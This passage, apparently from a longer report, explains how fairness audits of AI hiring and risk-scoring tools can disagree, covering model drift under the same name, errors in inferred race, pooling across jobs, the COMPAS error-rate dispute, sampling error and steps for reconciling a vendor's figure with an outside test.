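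OpenAI's study of names used real conversations, which are private, so outsiders can copy the method but can't rerun the test. Google's November 2025 model card for Gemini 3 Pro gave its automated safety results as changes from Gemini 2.5 Pro, so outsiders can't reproduce a score from it. In *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should at least disclose enough for outside researchers to study how developers' choices affect fairness. They also point out that scores for a model alone can't show how fair it will be in use, because people interpret and act on its output in different ways.

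Readers of headlines can easily confuse the two kinds of comparison. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that three newer Claude models had scored 99% for even-handedness. *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), an article on the automated news site The Stochastic Parrot, describes a test of two of these models on 36 pairs of prompts that the site chose. A grader from another company passed them on 34 to 36 of the pairs. This result doesn't confirm Anthropic's score, because the test was different and very small. A model that passes all 36 pairs could still fail about 8% of such pairs in the long run.

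### Outside tests on hiring

Most outside researchers choose a task closer to real decisions. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions (2026)* describes a paired test in a Japanese setting, in which five models scored identical CVs with a male or a female name. Across 2,976 pairs, the CV with the female name scored 0.16 points higher on average. The researchers also report an effect size for each model, the average gap within a pair divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread) of those gaps:

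| Model | Effect size in favour of women |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.34 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.31 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.15 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.07 |

Chance could explain the gap only for Llama. An effect of 0.2 is conventionally considered small, but a small gap in scores can matter a lot if many applicants are close to the cut-off for an interview. The study measured scores, which can't be converted into an impact ratio without knowing where an employer would set the cut-off.

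*Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (Bolzoni and Capraro, 2026) compared ten models and found that gender bias was common but varied greatly between them. An employer therefore can't assume that a result for one vendor's model applies to another's. The paper recommends that audits cover several vendors and continue over time.

### Screeners that look fair because they can't judge

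A model that can't distinguish qualified applicants from unqualified ones may still do very well on a fairness test. For example, a tool that recommends half of each group at random has an impact ratio of 1. Its error rates are also equal across groups, because it rejects half of the qualified applicants and recommends half of the unqualified ones in each group.

In *Fairness Is Not Enough*, Webster (2025) tested eight AI platforms that people use to screen résumés for both bias and competence. The first experiment compared matched résumés from invented applicants of different races and genders. Some models gave applicants lower scores when the résumé signalled their race or gender, while others showed patterns of scoring that changed with the job. The second experiment tested whether the platforms could do the task, using résumés that didn't fit the job or had manipulated keywords. Several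 models that had looked relatively unbiased couldn't tell relevant from irrelevant experience.

Webster calls this the "illusion of neutrality" and proposes that auditors always test competence as well as bias. A screener that treats men and women equally is of little use if it gives a pastry chef and an accountant the same score for an accounting job. Newer models may judge résumés better than those of 2025, but the competence test is easy to run.

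### The same model name a year later

Even a sound test describes a model only as it was that day. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) repeated one experiment over 13 months to examine how quickly such results go out of date. Models from OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek, Mistral and Anthropic read a pitch for a start-up and decided whether to invest and how much. The founders differed only in gender, origin and university.

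The founders had 36 names, three for each gender in six origin groups: white American, French, Han Chinese, Latinx, Kurdish and Roma. Several names per group are better than one, because a single name may have associations of its own. *Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models (2026)*, which also varied names and universities, used only one name for each of its three origins. However, ChatGPT generated Facchini's names, and nobody checked whether people read them as intended.

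Half the invented founders had attended Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua, and the other half the University of Utah, the University of Sussex or the Harbin Institute of Technology. There were 216 combinations in all, and each model judged every combination 25 times, which took 5,400 calls per run. Facchini tested four models in September 2025, six in September 2026, and six again in October 2026, when each model was run with six different pitches. The tests took 248,400 calls in total.

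Of the four models from 2025, only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available under the same name a year later. The prompts were identical to the last byte. The table gives some of the effects on the amount invested, each measured as the difference between two groups' average amounts divided by the standard deviation:

| Comparison | Sept. 2025 | Sept. 2026 | Oct. 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite university against other university | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
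| Woman against man | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| French name against white American name | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Roma name against white American name | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Chinese university against US university | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
| British university against US university | −0.14 | −0.03 | −0.05 |

The advantage of an elite university fell from €16,950 to €12,966, and the advantage of a French name disappeared. Taken together, the nine effects Facchini measured changed more than chance would explain (*p* = 0.005).

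It is less certain which of the nine effects changed. Several did if the test is based on the thousands of calls. But the experiment has only 36 names, and a result meant to apply to other founders has to be tested against the variation between names. No single change is statistically significant on that stricter test after correcting for testing nine effects at once. So an auditor could say that the 2025 results no longer describe the model, but couldn't say with confidence that it has stopped favouring French names.

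The cause is also unknown. OpenAI may have changed how it runs the model or served a different model under the same name, and the answers don't show which. Facchini didn't record which model the server reported in the 2025 run, so the evidence that GPT-4.1 gave those answers is the code that requested it. Facchini also developed the main hypotheses after seeing the 2025 and 2026 data. These are reasons to repeat the study, though GPT-4.1's results were stable between September and October 2026, which suggests that the change over the year wasn't just noise.

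Other models were less stable. For Claude Fable 5.1, the effect of an elite university rose from 0.71 to 0.88 in five weeks, a change that did pass the stricter test. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the effect halved from 0.34 to 0.17, but it had also moved between 0.27 and 0.42 within a single run. Facchini repeated the test on each model only once, after five weeks, so neither that study nor an audit done in one afternoon can show how much the results normally vary.

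Fable 5.1 can also be compared directly with a developer's figures, because it is the same model as Mythos 5.1. Its bias scores on BBQ were close to zero. In Facchini's test two weeks after its release, it gave women more money than men for identical pitches, an effect of 0.41, which an investor who relied on the BBQ scores would not have expected. Both results can be right, because a model can avoid stereotypes when it answers questions and still favour one group when it allocates money.

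### When a new model takes over

When a model is retired, companies that use it usually move to its successor, but their audit of the old model doesn't apply to the new one. In all four of Facchini's pairs of old and new models, the overall pattern of effects differed. Only the two OpenAI models ran on the same day. In the other three pairs, the older model ran a year earlier, so the passage of time may explain part of the difference.

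Looking only at the amounts founders received would have misled an auditor of DeepSeek's new model. Among founders who got money, the advantage of having attended an elite university fell from €30,435 to €9,403. But the gap in funding rates between elite founders and others grew from 7 percentage points to 33 in favor of elite founders. When founders who got nothing are counted as zero, the advantage more than doubled, from €31,421 to €75,055.

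With Mistral, the answer depends on the unit. The gap in euros fell from €24,084 to €19,691, yet the effect size rose from 0.23 to 0.51. The new model's amounts varied much less, with a standard deviation of €39,000 instead of €106,000, and dividing by a smaller number gives a larger effect:

$$\frac{24{,}084}{106{,}000} \approx 0.23 \qquad \frac{19{,}691}{39{,}000} \approx 0.50$$

The direction of the bias was much more stable than its size. Founders from elite universities got more money in all 16 runs with the original pitch, and so did women. With six pitches in different industries, the elite advantage appeared in 33 of 36 combinations of model and pitch, and all three exceptions came from GPT-5.6 Sol. Facchini concludes that language models as a class have this bias, probably because developers train them on similar data. That is plausible for elite universities, but the advantage of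 French names disappeared, which suggests that some biases don't last. The study used education because its effect is large enough to track. Education isn't a protected attribute, and Facchini doesn't claim that favouring elite universities is unfair.

### How long an audit stays valid

An auditor would at least need to know when a model changes. Facchini examined 43 passages from the documents of the five developers and Together AI, the platform that hosted the DeepSeek models. None of the contracts promised a stable model or advance notice of changes. Some of the companies do state notice periods for retiring a model in their online documentation, which they can edit at any time:

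| Company | Stated notice for standard models | Notice in practice |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months for GPT-4.1 |
| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months for Mistral Large 2411 |
| Google | None | About 3.5 months for Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| Together AI | 2–3 weeks | Unclear for DeepSeek-V3.1 |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Fable 5.1 still in service |

OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but OpenAI gave no reason in this case. Companies can make changes short of retirement without notice. Since 8 October 2026, Google has sent requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash, a change it announced in a changelog. OpenAI says in its documentation that its infrastructure settings change a few times a year and can alter a model's output. One author coded all the passages with help from a language model, so the coding may contain mistakes, but readers can check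 each entry in the public coding table.

Under New York's hiring law, an audit remains valid for up to a year. None of the stated notice periods for retiring a model is that long. Anthropic says it won't retire Fable 5.1 before 1 September 2027, a year after its release, but a model can change while still in service. GPT-4.1's results changed within a year under the same name. The developers' own scores also go out of date quickly. In August 2026, about a month after GPT-5.6 came out, OpenAI released an update with its own card. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) appeared ten weeks after the card for version 5.1. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that scores from earlier cards generally aren't comparable with its own, and that its figures for older models may come from later versions of them.

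Facchini therefore proposes to tie audits to changes in the model instead of the calendar:

- Regulators should require a new audit whenever the model changes, and developers should have to announce such changes.
- Every answer should carry a record of the model version that produced it.
- Auditors should test whole classes of models, because a bias that all of them share will probably outlast any one of them.
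- Regulators shouldn't accept notice periods in editable documentation as evidence that a model is stable.
- Companies that use a model should keep checking it themselves.

The version record would probably help most for the least effort. It would have to cover safety filters and server settings as well as the model, because Anthropic returned Fable 5 to service in July 2026 with a new safety filter and an otherwise unchanged model. Audits of whole classes of models are less useful to an employer. They can show the direction in which models tend to be biased, but an impact ratio depends on the size of the gap, which differed from model to model.

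Regular checks by the user would also catch unannounced changes, but each check needs many calls to the model. With 5,400 calls per run, Facchini could reliably detect a change of 0.10 in the effect of an elite university. The smallest detectable change is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of calls, so a company that makes 500 calls could reliably detect only changes of at least about 0.33, which is more than any change in GPT-4.1 over the whole year.

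A company can avoid much of the problem by running a model with downloadable weights on its own servers. The company then decides when the model changes, so an audit stays valid for longer if the settings and task also stay the same.

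## Why two honest measurements can disagree

Two tests of a model can give different results because the model changed between them. But two careful auditors can also get different results from an unchanged system. They may group the applicants differently, guess some people's race wrongly, ask different questions, define fairness differently or have data on different people. In each case, you can use simple arithmetic to work out how large the disagreement can become.

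### Pooling different jobs

Suppose a tool screens applicants for two kinds of job, with these results:

| | White applicants who pass | Black applicants who pass |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | 300 of 500 (60%) | 80 of 200 (40%) |
| Warehouse | 250 of 500 (50%) | 480 of 800 (60%) |
| Both | 550 of 1,000 (55%) | 560 of 1,000 (56%) |

For finance jobs, the impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.40 / 0.60 = 0.67, and *z* is 4.8, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the disparity. But in the pooled figures, Black applicants do slightly better than white applicants.

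A group's pooled rate is an average of its rates in the separate jobs, weighted by where its members applied:

$$\text{pooled rate} = \sum_j w_j s_j$$

Here *w* is the share of the group's applications that went to job *j*, and *s* is the group's selection rate in that job. For Black applicants, the overall selection rate is 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 60% = 56%. Most of them applied for warehouse work, where the tool favours them, so the finance result has little weight in that rate.

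Pooling can also produce a disparity that doesn't exist in any of the jobs. If the tool passed 20% of both groups in finance and 60% of both in the warehouse, the pooled rates would be 40% for white applicants and 52% for Black applicants, giving white applicants an impact ratio of 0.77 even though the tool treats the groups identically in each job. This is a form of Simpson's paradox, in which combined data show a pattern that the separate parts don't.

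The pooled figure correctly describes how each group fared overall, including the effect of where its members applied, but it can't show whether the finance screening disadvantages Black applicants. Bommasani and colleagues found hidden disparities of this kind in pymetrics's records. They give the extreme example of a tool that recommends only men as doctors and only women as nurses, which could still recommend men and women at equal rates overall.

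Pooling several years of data can also hide changes over time. Galdón-Clavell reports that about 18% of candidates at Barcelona's employment agency reached a shortlist in 2017 and about 9% in 2022, while the gap between men and women narrowed. A single figure for the whole period would not describe either year accurately.

### Errors in inferred race

An auditor who infers race will put some people in the wrong group. Suppose there are only two groups, white and Black. Let *a* be the share of people labelled white who really are white, and *b* the share of people labelled Black who really are Black. If the true selection rates are *s*<sub>W</sub> and *s*<sub>B</sub>, the auditor measures these rates instead:

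$$\text{labelled white: } a\,s_W + (1-a)\,s_B \qquad \text{labelled Black: } b\,s_B + (1-b)\,s_W$$

Subtracting the second from the first gives

$$\text{measured gap} = (s_W - s_B)\times(a + b - 1)$$

Suppose two groups have true selection rates of 60% and 47%, and that 95% of the people labeled as the first group (*a* = 0.95) and 80% of those labeled as the second (*b* = 0.80) are labeled correctly. The measured rates are then 59.35% and 49.6%. The gap shrinks from 13 percentage points to 9.75, and the impact ratio rises from 0.78 to 0.84, which is above the four-fifths threshold of 0.80.

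An auditor who knows *a* and *b* can divide the measured gap by *a* + *b* − 1 to recover the true one, but it is easy to use the wrong accuracy figure. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) compared inferred race with the race that 1.85 million North Carolina voters had stated. Of the people labelled Black, 74% were Black, and this is the figure that belongs in the formula. The figure that could be mistaken for it, the share of Black voters who were labelled Black, was 65%.

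With more than two groups, no single factor describes how much the measured disparity shrinks. *Coarsening Latent-Class Probabilities* (2026) reports a trial audit of income data with four racial groups. Giving each person one definite label preserved between 46% and 90% of the disparity, depending on which combination of groups the analyst compared.

#### When errors widen the gap

The formula assumes that labelling errors are unrelated to outcomes, so that mislabelled Black applicants pass as often as other Black applicants, and likewise for white applicants. When that isn't true, the errors can make a gap look larger. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) gives an example. A lender approves everyone in a rich neighbourhood, where 70 residents belong to group A and 30 to group B. It rejects everyone in a poor neighbourhood, where the numbers are reversed. The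 true approval rates are 70% for group A and 30% for group B, a gap of 40 points.

An auditor who infers race from address will label everyone in the rich neighbourhood as A and everyone in the poor one as B. The measured gap is then 100 points. The formula predicts 40 × (0.7 + 0.7 − 1) = 16 points because it doesn't account for address determining both the label and the loan.

Chen and colleagues found a milder version of this in about 17 million US mortgage applications that recorded applicants' stated race. They inferred race from neighbourhood alone and assigned a label only when the probability exceeded a threshold. This overstated the racial gaps in approval, and the error tended to grow with the threshold. A high threshold kept mainly those Black and Hispanic applicants who lived in neighbourhoods where their own group dominated, and they had lower approval rates than Black and Hispanic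 applicants elsewhere. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% also increased the share of applicants without a label from 6.5% to 63%.

The researchers also tried counting each applicant partly in every group, in proportion to the probabilities. This method understated the gaps. Two auditors with the same applications and probabilities could therefore have erred in opposite directions. The threshold also affected the results when Guidehouse tested Meta's method on invented users.

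Such choices can be expensive. US lenders generally may not ask for race on loans other than mortgages, so regulators have had to infer it. Chen and colleagues write that inferred race supported a $98 million penalty against a car-loan company, and that the case was controversial partly because the method seemed to exaggerate disparities. Their results show how inferring race can do this, but the regulators also used surnames, so the size of the error in the mortgage data doesn't carry over to that case.

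Xin and colleagues separated the two effects of mislabelling. They matched each voter in 100 North Carolina ZIP codes to the average car insurance premium for a standard driver of the same age and sex in the same ZIP code. The table shows how much more each group paid per month than white voters:

| | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated race | $2.66 | $3.55 | $2.04 |
| Stated race, after the shrinkage from mislabelling | $1.71 | $2.52 | $1.68 |
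| Inferred race | $3.42 | $3.32 | $1.77 |

If labeling errors had been unrelated to premiums, the auditor would have measured a gap for Black voters about a third too small. Instead, the measured gap would have been more than a quarter too large. The likely reason is that white people in mostly Black ZIP codes with high premiums are more likely to be labeled "Black", and Black people in mostly white, cheaper ZIP codes are more likely to be labeled "white". The measured gaps for Hispanic and Asian voters were still too small. Car insurance is an extreme case because the price in these data depends directly on the ZIP code. An applicant's address usually matters less in hiring.

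#### Married women's surnames

Many women take their husband's surname, which can point to his race instead of theirs. *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation* (Dasanaike, 2026) compared inferred race with stated race for more than 38 million voters in six states. The method, which used first names as well as surnames and addresses, correctly identified 64.8% of Asian men but only 55.2% of Asian women. It correctly identified 85.8% of Hispanic men and 79.0% of Hispanic women.

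North Carolina's older voter files show how much of this comes from marriage. Dasanaike looked at women who had changed their surname and now shared it with a man of another race in their household. The method identified 10.9% of the Hispanic women in this group as Hispanic from their current surname, and 50.6% from their earlier one.

These errors distort an estimate only if the women concerned also have different outcomes. Dasanaike's formula for the distortion, when each woman counts in proportion to her estimated probability of belonging to the group, amounts to

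$$\text{bias} = (m - w)\times\delta \qquad w = \frac{m\,c_1}{m\,c_1 + (1-m)\,c_2}$$

Here *m* is the share of women in the group who have the surname of a husband of another race, and *w* is their weight in the estimate. The method gives these women's true race an average probability of *c*<sub>1</sub>, and gives that of the group's other women an average of *c*<sub>2</sub>. The other women's average outcome minus that of the women with such surnames is *δ*. Suppose *m* is 13%, about the share among Asian women in the study, *c*<sub>1</sub> is 0.15 and *c*<sub>2</sub> is 0.60. Then *w* is 3.6%. If the pass rate on a hiring test is 10 percentage points higher for women with such surnames than for the others, the estimated pass rate for Asian women will be about 0.9 points too low. That error would seldom change the result of a hiring audit by itself, but the formula leaves out women of other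 races whom the method wrongly counts as Asian.

More refined methods don't entirely remove the problem. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023) shows that the standard estimate is biased unless the outcome is unrelated to race among people with the same surname and residence. The paper offers a corrected method, which assumes that surname is unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race and place. Surnames taken at marriage can violate this assumption. When Dasanaike applied the corrected method to party registration, it nearly doubled the gap between Asian men and women.

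### Real applicants and identical applicants

An impact ratio reflects every difference between real applicants, while a paired test changes only the name or another sign of race. The two results can therefore point in opposite directions.

Suppose 60% of white applicants and 40% of Black applicants hold a certificate. The tool recommends 80% of white applicants with the certificate and 20% of those without it. For Black applicants, the rates are 85% and 25%. A paired test will show a five-point advantage for Black applicants. But the overall selection rate is 56% for white applicants and 49% for Black applicants, because a smaller share of Black applicants hold the certificate.

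The gap splits into two parts:

$$s_W - s_B = \sum_q v_q\,(s_{W,q} - s_{B,q}) + \sum_q (v_q - u_q)\,s_{B,q}$$

Here *q* is a level of qualification, *v* is the share of white applicants at that level, and *u* is the share of Black applicants at that level. The first sum is the gap between equally qualified people, −5 points. The second is the effect of different qualifications, 0.2 × 85 − 0.2 × 25 = 12 points. The two add up to the observed gap of 7 points.

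In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), Gaebler, Goel and colleagues took both measurements on the same applications. They obtained the files of 801 applicants for teaching jobs in a Texas school district and had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 rate each one from 1 to 5. With a pass mark of 4, white applicants passed more often than Black and Hispanic applicants. With a pass mark of 5, they passed less often, and with a pass mark of 3, the groups passed at nearly equal rates.

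The team then made eight versions of each application, with names, pronouns and other details suggesting a particular race and sex. GPT-3.5 gave the versions with Black, Hispanic and Asian names moderately higher scores than those with white names. So at a pass mark of 4, an auditor would have reported a disadvantage for Black applicants after calculating impact ratios, but an advantage after running a paired test. The impact ratios were imprecise, so part of this difference may be due to chance.

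Removing names and pronouns from the applications barely changed the impact ratios. Race may still have had an influence, because language models could often infer an applicant's race from what remained. Gaebler and colleagues therefore regard a paired test as a conservative measure that can miss indirect effects.

#### What to hold equal

Auditors who study real applicants can also compare people with similar qualifications, but they must choose which characteristics to include. In the car insurance data, the gap between Black and white voters, based on stated race, was $2.66 a month. Among people of the same age group and sex, it was $2.55. When Xin and colleagues also adjusted for ZIP code income, poverty and unemployment, it fell to $1.74. The first figure is useful for judging whether Black drivers pay more, and the last for judging whether they pay more than white drivers in similarly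 poor areas.

An auditor can nearly always shrink a gap by adjusting for something that correlates with race or sex, so each adjustment needs a justification. At the Barcelona agency, candidates with more education reached a shortlist about 40% less often than high school graduates. Women made up 58–62% of several of the more educated groups but only 37% of people with a secondary certificate. Comparing men and women with the same education would probably narrow the gap between them. That adjustment would be reasonable if the vacancies called for less educated candidates, but it would hide part of the problem if the agency passed over more educated candidates without good reason.

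Sometimes the data needed for an adjustment don't exist. Spanish candidates reached a shortlist in 10.27% of cases and candidates from other EU countries in 5.80%, a ratio of 0.56. The agency's file has no information on language skills, so Galdón-Clavell couldn't tell how much of the gap would remain among candidates who spoke the language equally well.

Two auditors may also count different things, as when Meta measures an ad's appearances and its critics measure the people it reaches.

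### The dispute over COMPAS

Two definitions of fairness can lead to opposite conclusions even when the people and outcomes are the same and no adjustments are made. The best-known example is the 2016 dispute over COMPAS, a program that scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their estimated risk of reoffending. In *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, Larson, Mattu and colleagues (2016) at the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores with what defendants in Broward County, Florida, did over the next two years, treating scores of 5 or more as high risk.

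Among defendants who did not reoffend, 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants had a high score. Among those who reoffended, 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants had a low score. ProPublica concluded that the program was biased against Black defendants.

Northpointe, which made COMPAS, analyzed ProPublica's data, and its *Response to ProPublica* "unequivocally rejects" the finding of racial bias. The company mainly argued that a high score indicated a similar likelihood of reoffending for Black and white defendants. ProPublica's own figures support this, since 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants with a high score reoffended.

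Both sides had calculated their figures correctly. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two findings are mathematically linked. The link involves four quantities, each calculated separately for each group:

- *p*, the base rate, is the share of defendants who reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of high-risk defendants who reoffend.
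- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders with a low score.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders with a high score.

In a group of *N* defendants, *pN* reoffend, and *pN*(1 − FNR) of these have a high score. They make up the share PPV of everyone with a high score. For each of them there are therefore (1 − PPV)/PPV people with a high score who don't reoffend. Multiplying the two gives the number of false positives, and dividing by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who don't reoffend gives

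$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\times(1-\text{FNR})$$

Suppose PPV is 0.6 and FNR is 0.35 in both groups, but the base rates are 50% and 40%:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Reoffend | 600 | 480 |
| Reoffend, high score | 390 | 312 |
| All with a high score | 650 | 520 |
| Don't reoffend, high score | 260 | 208 |
| Don't reoffend | 600 | 720 |
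| False positive rate | 43% | 29% |

High scorers reoffend at the same rate in both groups, so the score has the same positive predictive value (PPV) in each, but people who don't reoffend are much more likely to get a high score if they are in Group A. Lowering Group A's false positive rate to 29% without changing the PPV would raise its false negative rate from 35% to 57%. As long as the groups' base rates of reoffending differ and the scores are imperfect, no instrument can give both groups the same PPV, false positive rate and false negative rate.

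Base rates differed in ProPublica's data, at 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Putting these into the equation with the other figures above gives false positive rates of 44% and 23%, almost exactly what ProPublica reported. Critics had objected that ProPublica set the cut-off for high risk too low, but Chouldechova found that a substantial imbalance in error rates remained at higher cut-offs.

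#### Which definition matters

Northpointe measured how likely someone with a high score is to reoffend, which is what a judge would want to know. A defendant who won't reoffend would want to know the risk of getting a high score anyway, and ProPublica measured that. If every high score added 12 months to a sentence, people in Group A who wouldn't have reoffended would serve an average of 1.7 months more than their counterparts in Group B.

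*Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues against treating equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness. It also notes that COMPAS doesn't use ProPublica's two categories. One reason for caution is that the rate depends on who else is in the group. If police arrested another 200 people from Group A who posed no risk, and all of them got low scores, the group's false positive rate would fall from 43% to 33%, even though nobody else's score had changed.

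Northpointe's measure has a comparable weakness, because it depends on the base rate. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a data preparation mistake by ProPublica had raised the overall two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake had little effect on the false positive rate, which is calculated only among people who didn't reoffend, or the false negative rate, which is calculated only among those who did, but it changed the predictive values. In Group A, if the true base rate were 40% instead of 50% and the error rates stayed the same, PPV would drop from 60% to 50%.

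Both measures also rely on official records of reoffending. If police are more likely to arrest Black people for the same conduct, the records will exaggerate the difference in base rates, and changing the formula cannot correct that.

The same dispute can arise in hiring. A vendor may show that the people its tool recommends do equally well in the job whatever their race, while a critic shows that the tool rejects a larger share of suitable applicants from one group than from others.

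### Sampling error

Any figure from a limited number of people has a margin of error. For a difference between two selection rates, the 95% confidence interval is approximately

$$(s_A - s_B) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{s_A(1-s_A)}{n_A}+\frac{s_B(1-s_B)}{n_B}}$$

where *n* is the number of applicants in each group. If auditors drew many samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true difference.

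Suppose a tool recommends 58% of one group and 50% of another in the long run, a gap of 8 points. A company that checks 4,000 applicants from each group will usually measure a gap within about 2 points of the true one. An outsider who can test only 150 from each will usually be within about 11 points. The outsider could easily report a gap of 17 points, or none, without making a mistake.

Even a study with hundreds of applicants can have few in a particular group. About 80 of the 801 applicants in the Texas study were Hispanic and about 312 were white. If both groups had earned the top rating at the overall rate of 23%, the gap between them would have had a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way.

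Impact ratios have confidence intervals too. An auditor can get one by dividing and multiplying the ratio by

$$\exp\left(1.96\sqrt{\frac{1-s_A}{n_A s_A}+\frac{1-s_B}{n_B s_B}}\right)$$

The hypothetical employer selected 60% of its 200 applicants in Group A and 45% of its 100 applicants in Group B, for an impact ratio of 0.75. Dividing and multiplying that ratio by 1.28 gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.59 to 0.96. The disparity is statistically significant because the interval excludes 1. But the interval includes 0.8, so the data can't establish that the tool's long-run ratio is below the four-fifths threshold. A second auditor with another 300 applicants might well find a ratio of 0.85.

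A small sample can support a firm conclusion if the gap is large. The Barcelona data have only 285 entries for candidates recorded as non-binary or other, and about 10 of those entries (3.5%) led to a shortlist, compared with 11.9% for men. The confidence interval for the 3.5% extends to about 6%, still only half the men's rate. The interval may be somewhat too narrow, because the formula treats entries as independent and the same person can account for several.

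### Missing cases

A larger sample reduces sampling error but doesn't help if the wrong people are missing. Suppose an employer asks applicants for their race after telling them the result. Let *r*<sub>1</sub> be the share of successful applicants who answer and *r*<sub>0</sub> the share of rejected applicants who do. If a group's true selection rate is *s*, the auditor will measure

$$\frac{s\,r_1}{s\,r_1+(1-s)\,r_0}$$

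If the same share of successful and rejected applicants answer, the measured rate equals *s*, however low that share is. Suppose the true rates are 60% for white applicants and 45% for Black applicants. Among white applicants, 60% of the successful ones and 60% of the rejected ones answer. Among Black applicants, 70% of the successful ones answer but only 50% of the rejected ones. The measured rate for Black applicants is then 53% instead of 45%, and the impact ratio is 0.89 instead of 0.75. With a million applicants, the auditor would get the same wrong ratio with a very narrow confidence interval.

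Companies also drop cases for technical reasons. Guidehouse noted that Meta's calculation could leave out appearances of housing ads when Meta didn't know a user's ZIP code or sex, when the ZIP code had too few people to estimate race, or when an ad's audience was too small for Meta's privacy method. Guidehouse found that these omissions together were too few to affect Meta's coverage figures for late 2023. An outsider who sees only a published percentage can't check this.

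## How to reconcile a company's figure with an outside one

Real disputes usually involve several of these problems at once. Reconciling the figures means addressing the problems one at a time and recording how much of the disagreement each one explains. Suppose a vendor announces that its CV-screening tool has an impact ratio of 0.90 for Black applicants. A university team then tests the tool and reports 0.75, below the four-fifths threshold.

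### Write each claim as a full sentence

A complete claim specifies the outcome, the groups, the people, the period and the version of the system. The vendor's complete claim is that in 2025, across all jobs at all its clients, version 4 recommended interviews for applicants the vendor labelled Black 0.90 times as often as for applicants it labelled white. The researchers' is that in March 2026, version 4 recommended 240 of 400 applications for finance jobs under white-sounding names, and 180 of the same 400 under Black-sounding names. Both headlines can be true, because the claims concern different jobs and applicants and use different ways of deciding who is Black.

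This step comes first because each later step changes one part of a sentence, until the two sentences match as closely as possible. It's also easier to agree on the wording before anyone knows which side it helps.

The outsider should ask the company for any part that is missing. If the company won't answer, the outsider should write "unknown" instead of a best guess, and publish the list of unknowns. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026), for example, lists the dead ends in the published code, which an internal auditor could have asked the engineers about.

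### Match the version and the period

If the two sides tested different versions, no later calculation can correct for it. Checking the versions takes little effort, and the answer determines which records to request. In the invented case, the vendor's change log shows that version 4 ran unchanged from January 2025 until after the researchers' test, so neither figure needs adjusting for a version change. The periods still differ, which matters for the vendor's figure because the mix of real applicants may have changed by March 2026.

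The outsider should ask for the dates of every change, including changes to settings and pass marks, and for continued access to the old version. The company may say it has retired that version. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) discusses a hypothetical copyright case in which the developer argues that running retired models would cost too much. The developer could then offer other evidence, such as a limited search of its training data, but only if that would serve the same purpose.

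If no change log is available, outsiders can repeat the original test at intervals and save every answer with its date. Stable results are evidence against an unannounced change. If the results shift, the outsiders should limit any claim to the days when they ran the test.

### Match the people and the level of grouping

The researchers tested only finance jobs, so the vendor's figure has to cover the same jobs. Its records show:

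| | Labelled white, recommended | Labelled Black, recommended | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance jobs | 1,187 of 2,000 (59.35%) | 248 of 500 (49.6%) | 0.84 |
| Other jobs | 1,613 of 3,000 (53.8%) | 760 of 1,500 (50.7%) | 0.94 |
| All jobs | 2,800 of 5,000 (56.0%) | 1,008 of 2,000 (50.4%) | 0.90 |

The ratio of 0.90 was correct, but it mostly described jobs that the researchers hadn't tested.

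"Finance jobs" is itself a pool of positions and may hide differences between them. In pymetrics's records, Bommasani and colleagues found an overall ratio of 0.83 for Black applicants to business and financial positions, but 13.9% of the 115 positions they tested in that group had adverse impact. The outsider should therefore ask for counts by position and, if possible, test the same positions.

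If a vendor gives only the pooled rate, outsiders can tell almost nothing about the rate for one type of job. A quarter of the applicants labelled Black applied for finance jobs, so a pooled rate of 50.4% could mean that the tool recommended none of them and 67% of the others, or all of them and 34% of the others. If the vendor refuses to break down its figure, the researchers can broaden their test to cover the mix of jobs in the vendor's pool. They can also ask individual employers, who may have published counts under New York's audit law.

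### Recompute both figures with one metric

Once both figures cover the same jobs, the selection rates can be converted to the same measure. The researchers found rates of 60% and 45%, a gap of 15 percentage points and a ratio of 0.75. The vendor's finance records give a gap of 9.75 points and a ratio of 0.84. Both measures are worth keeping because the ratio shows whether a figure crosses the 0.8 threshold, while gaps are easier to correct and subtract from each other.

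This step has to come before any correction for mislabelling, because the correction works on selection rates and the gap between them and can't be applied directly to a ratio.

The outsider needs the number of applicants and the number of recommendations in each group. An outsider can't calculate the gap in selection rates from their ratio alone. A ratio of 0.90 means a gap of 6 percentage points if the tool recommends 60% of white applicants, but only 1 point if it recommends 10%. An outsider also can't calculate selection rates from error rates alone.

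### Correct for misclassified groups

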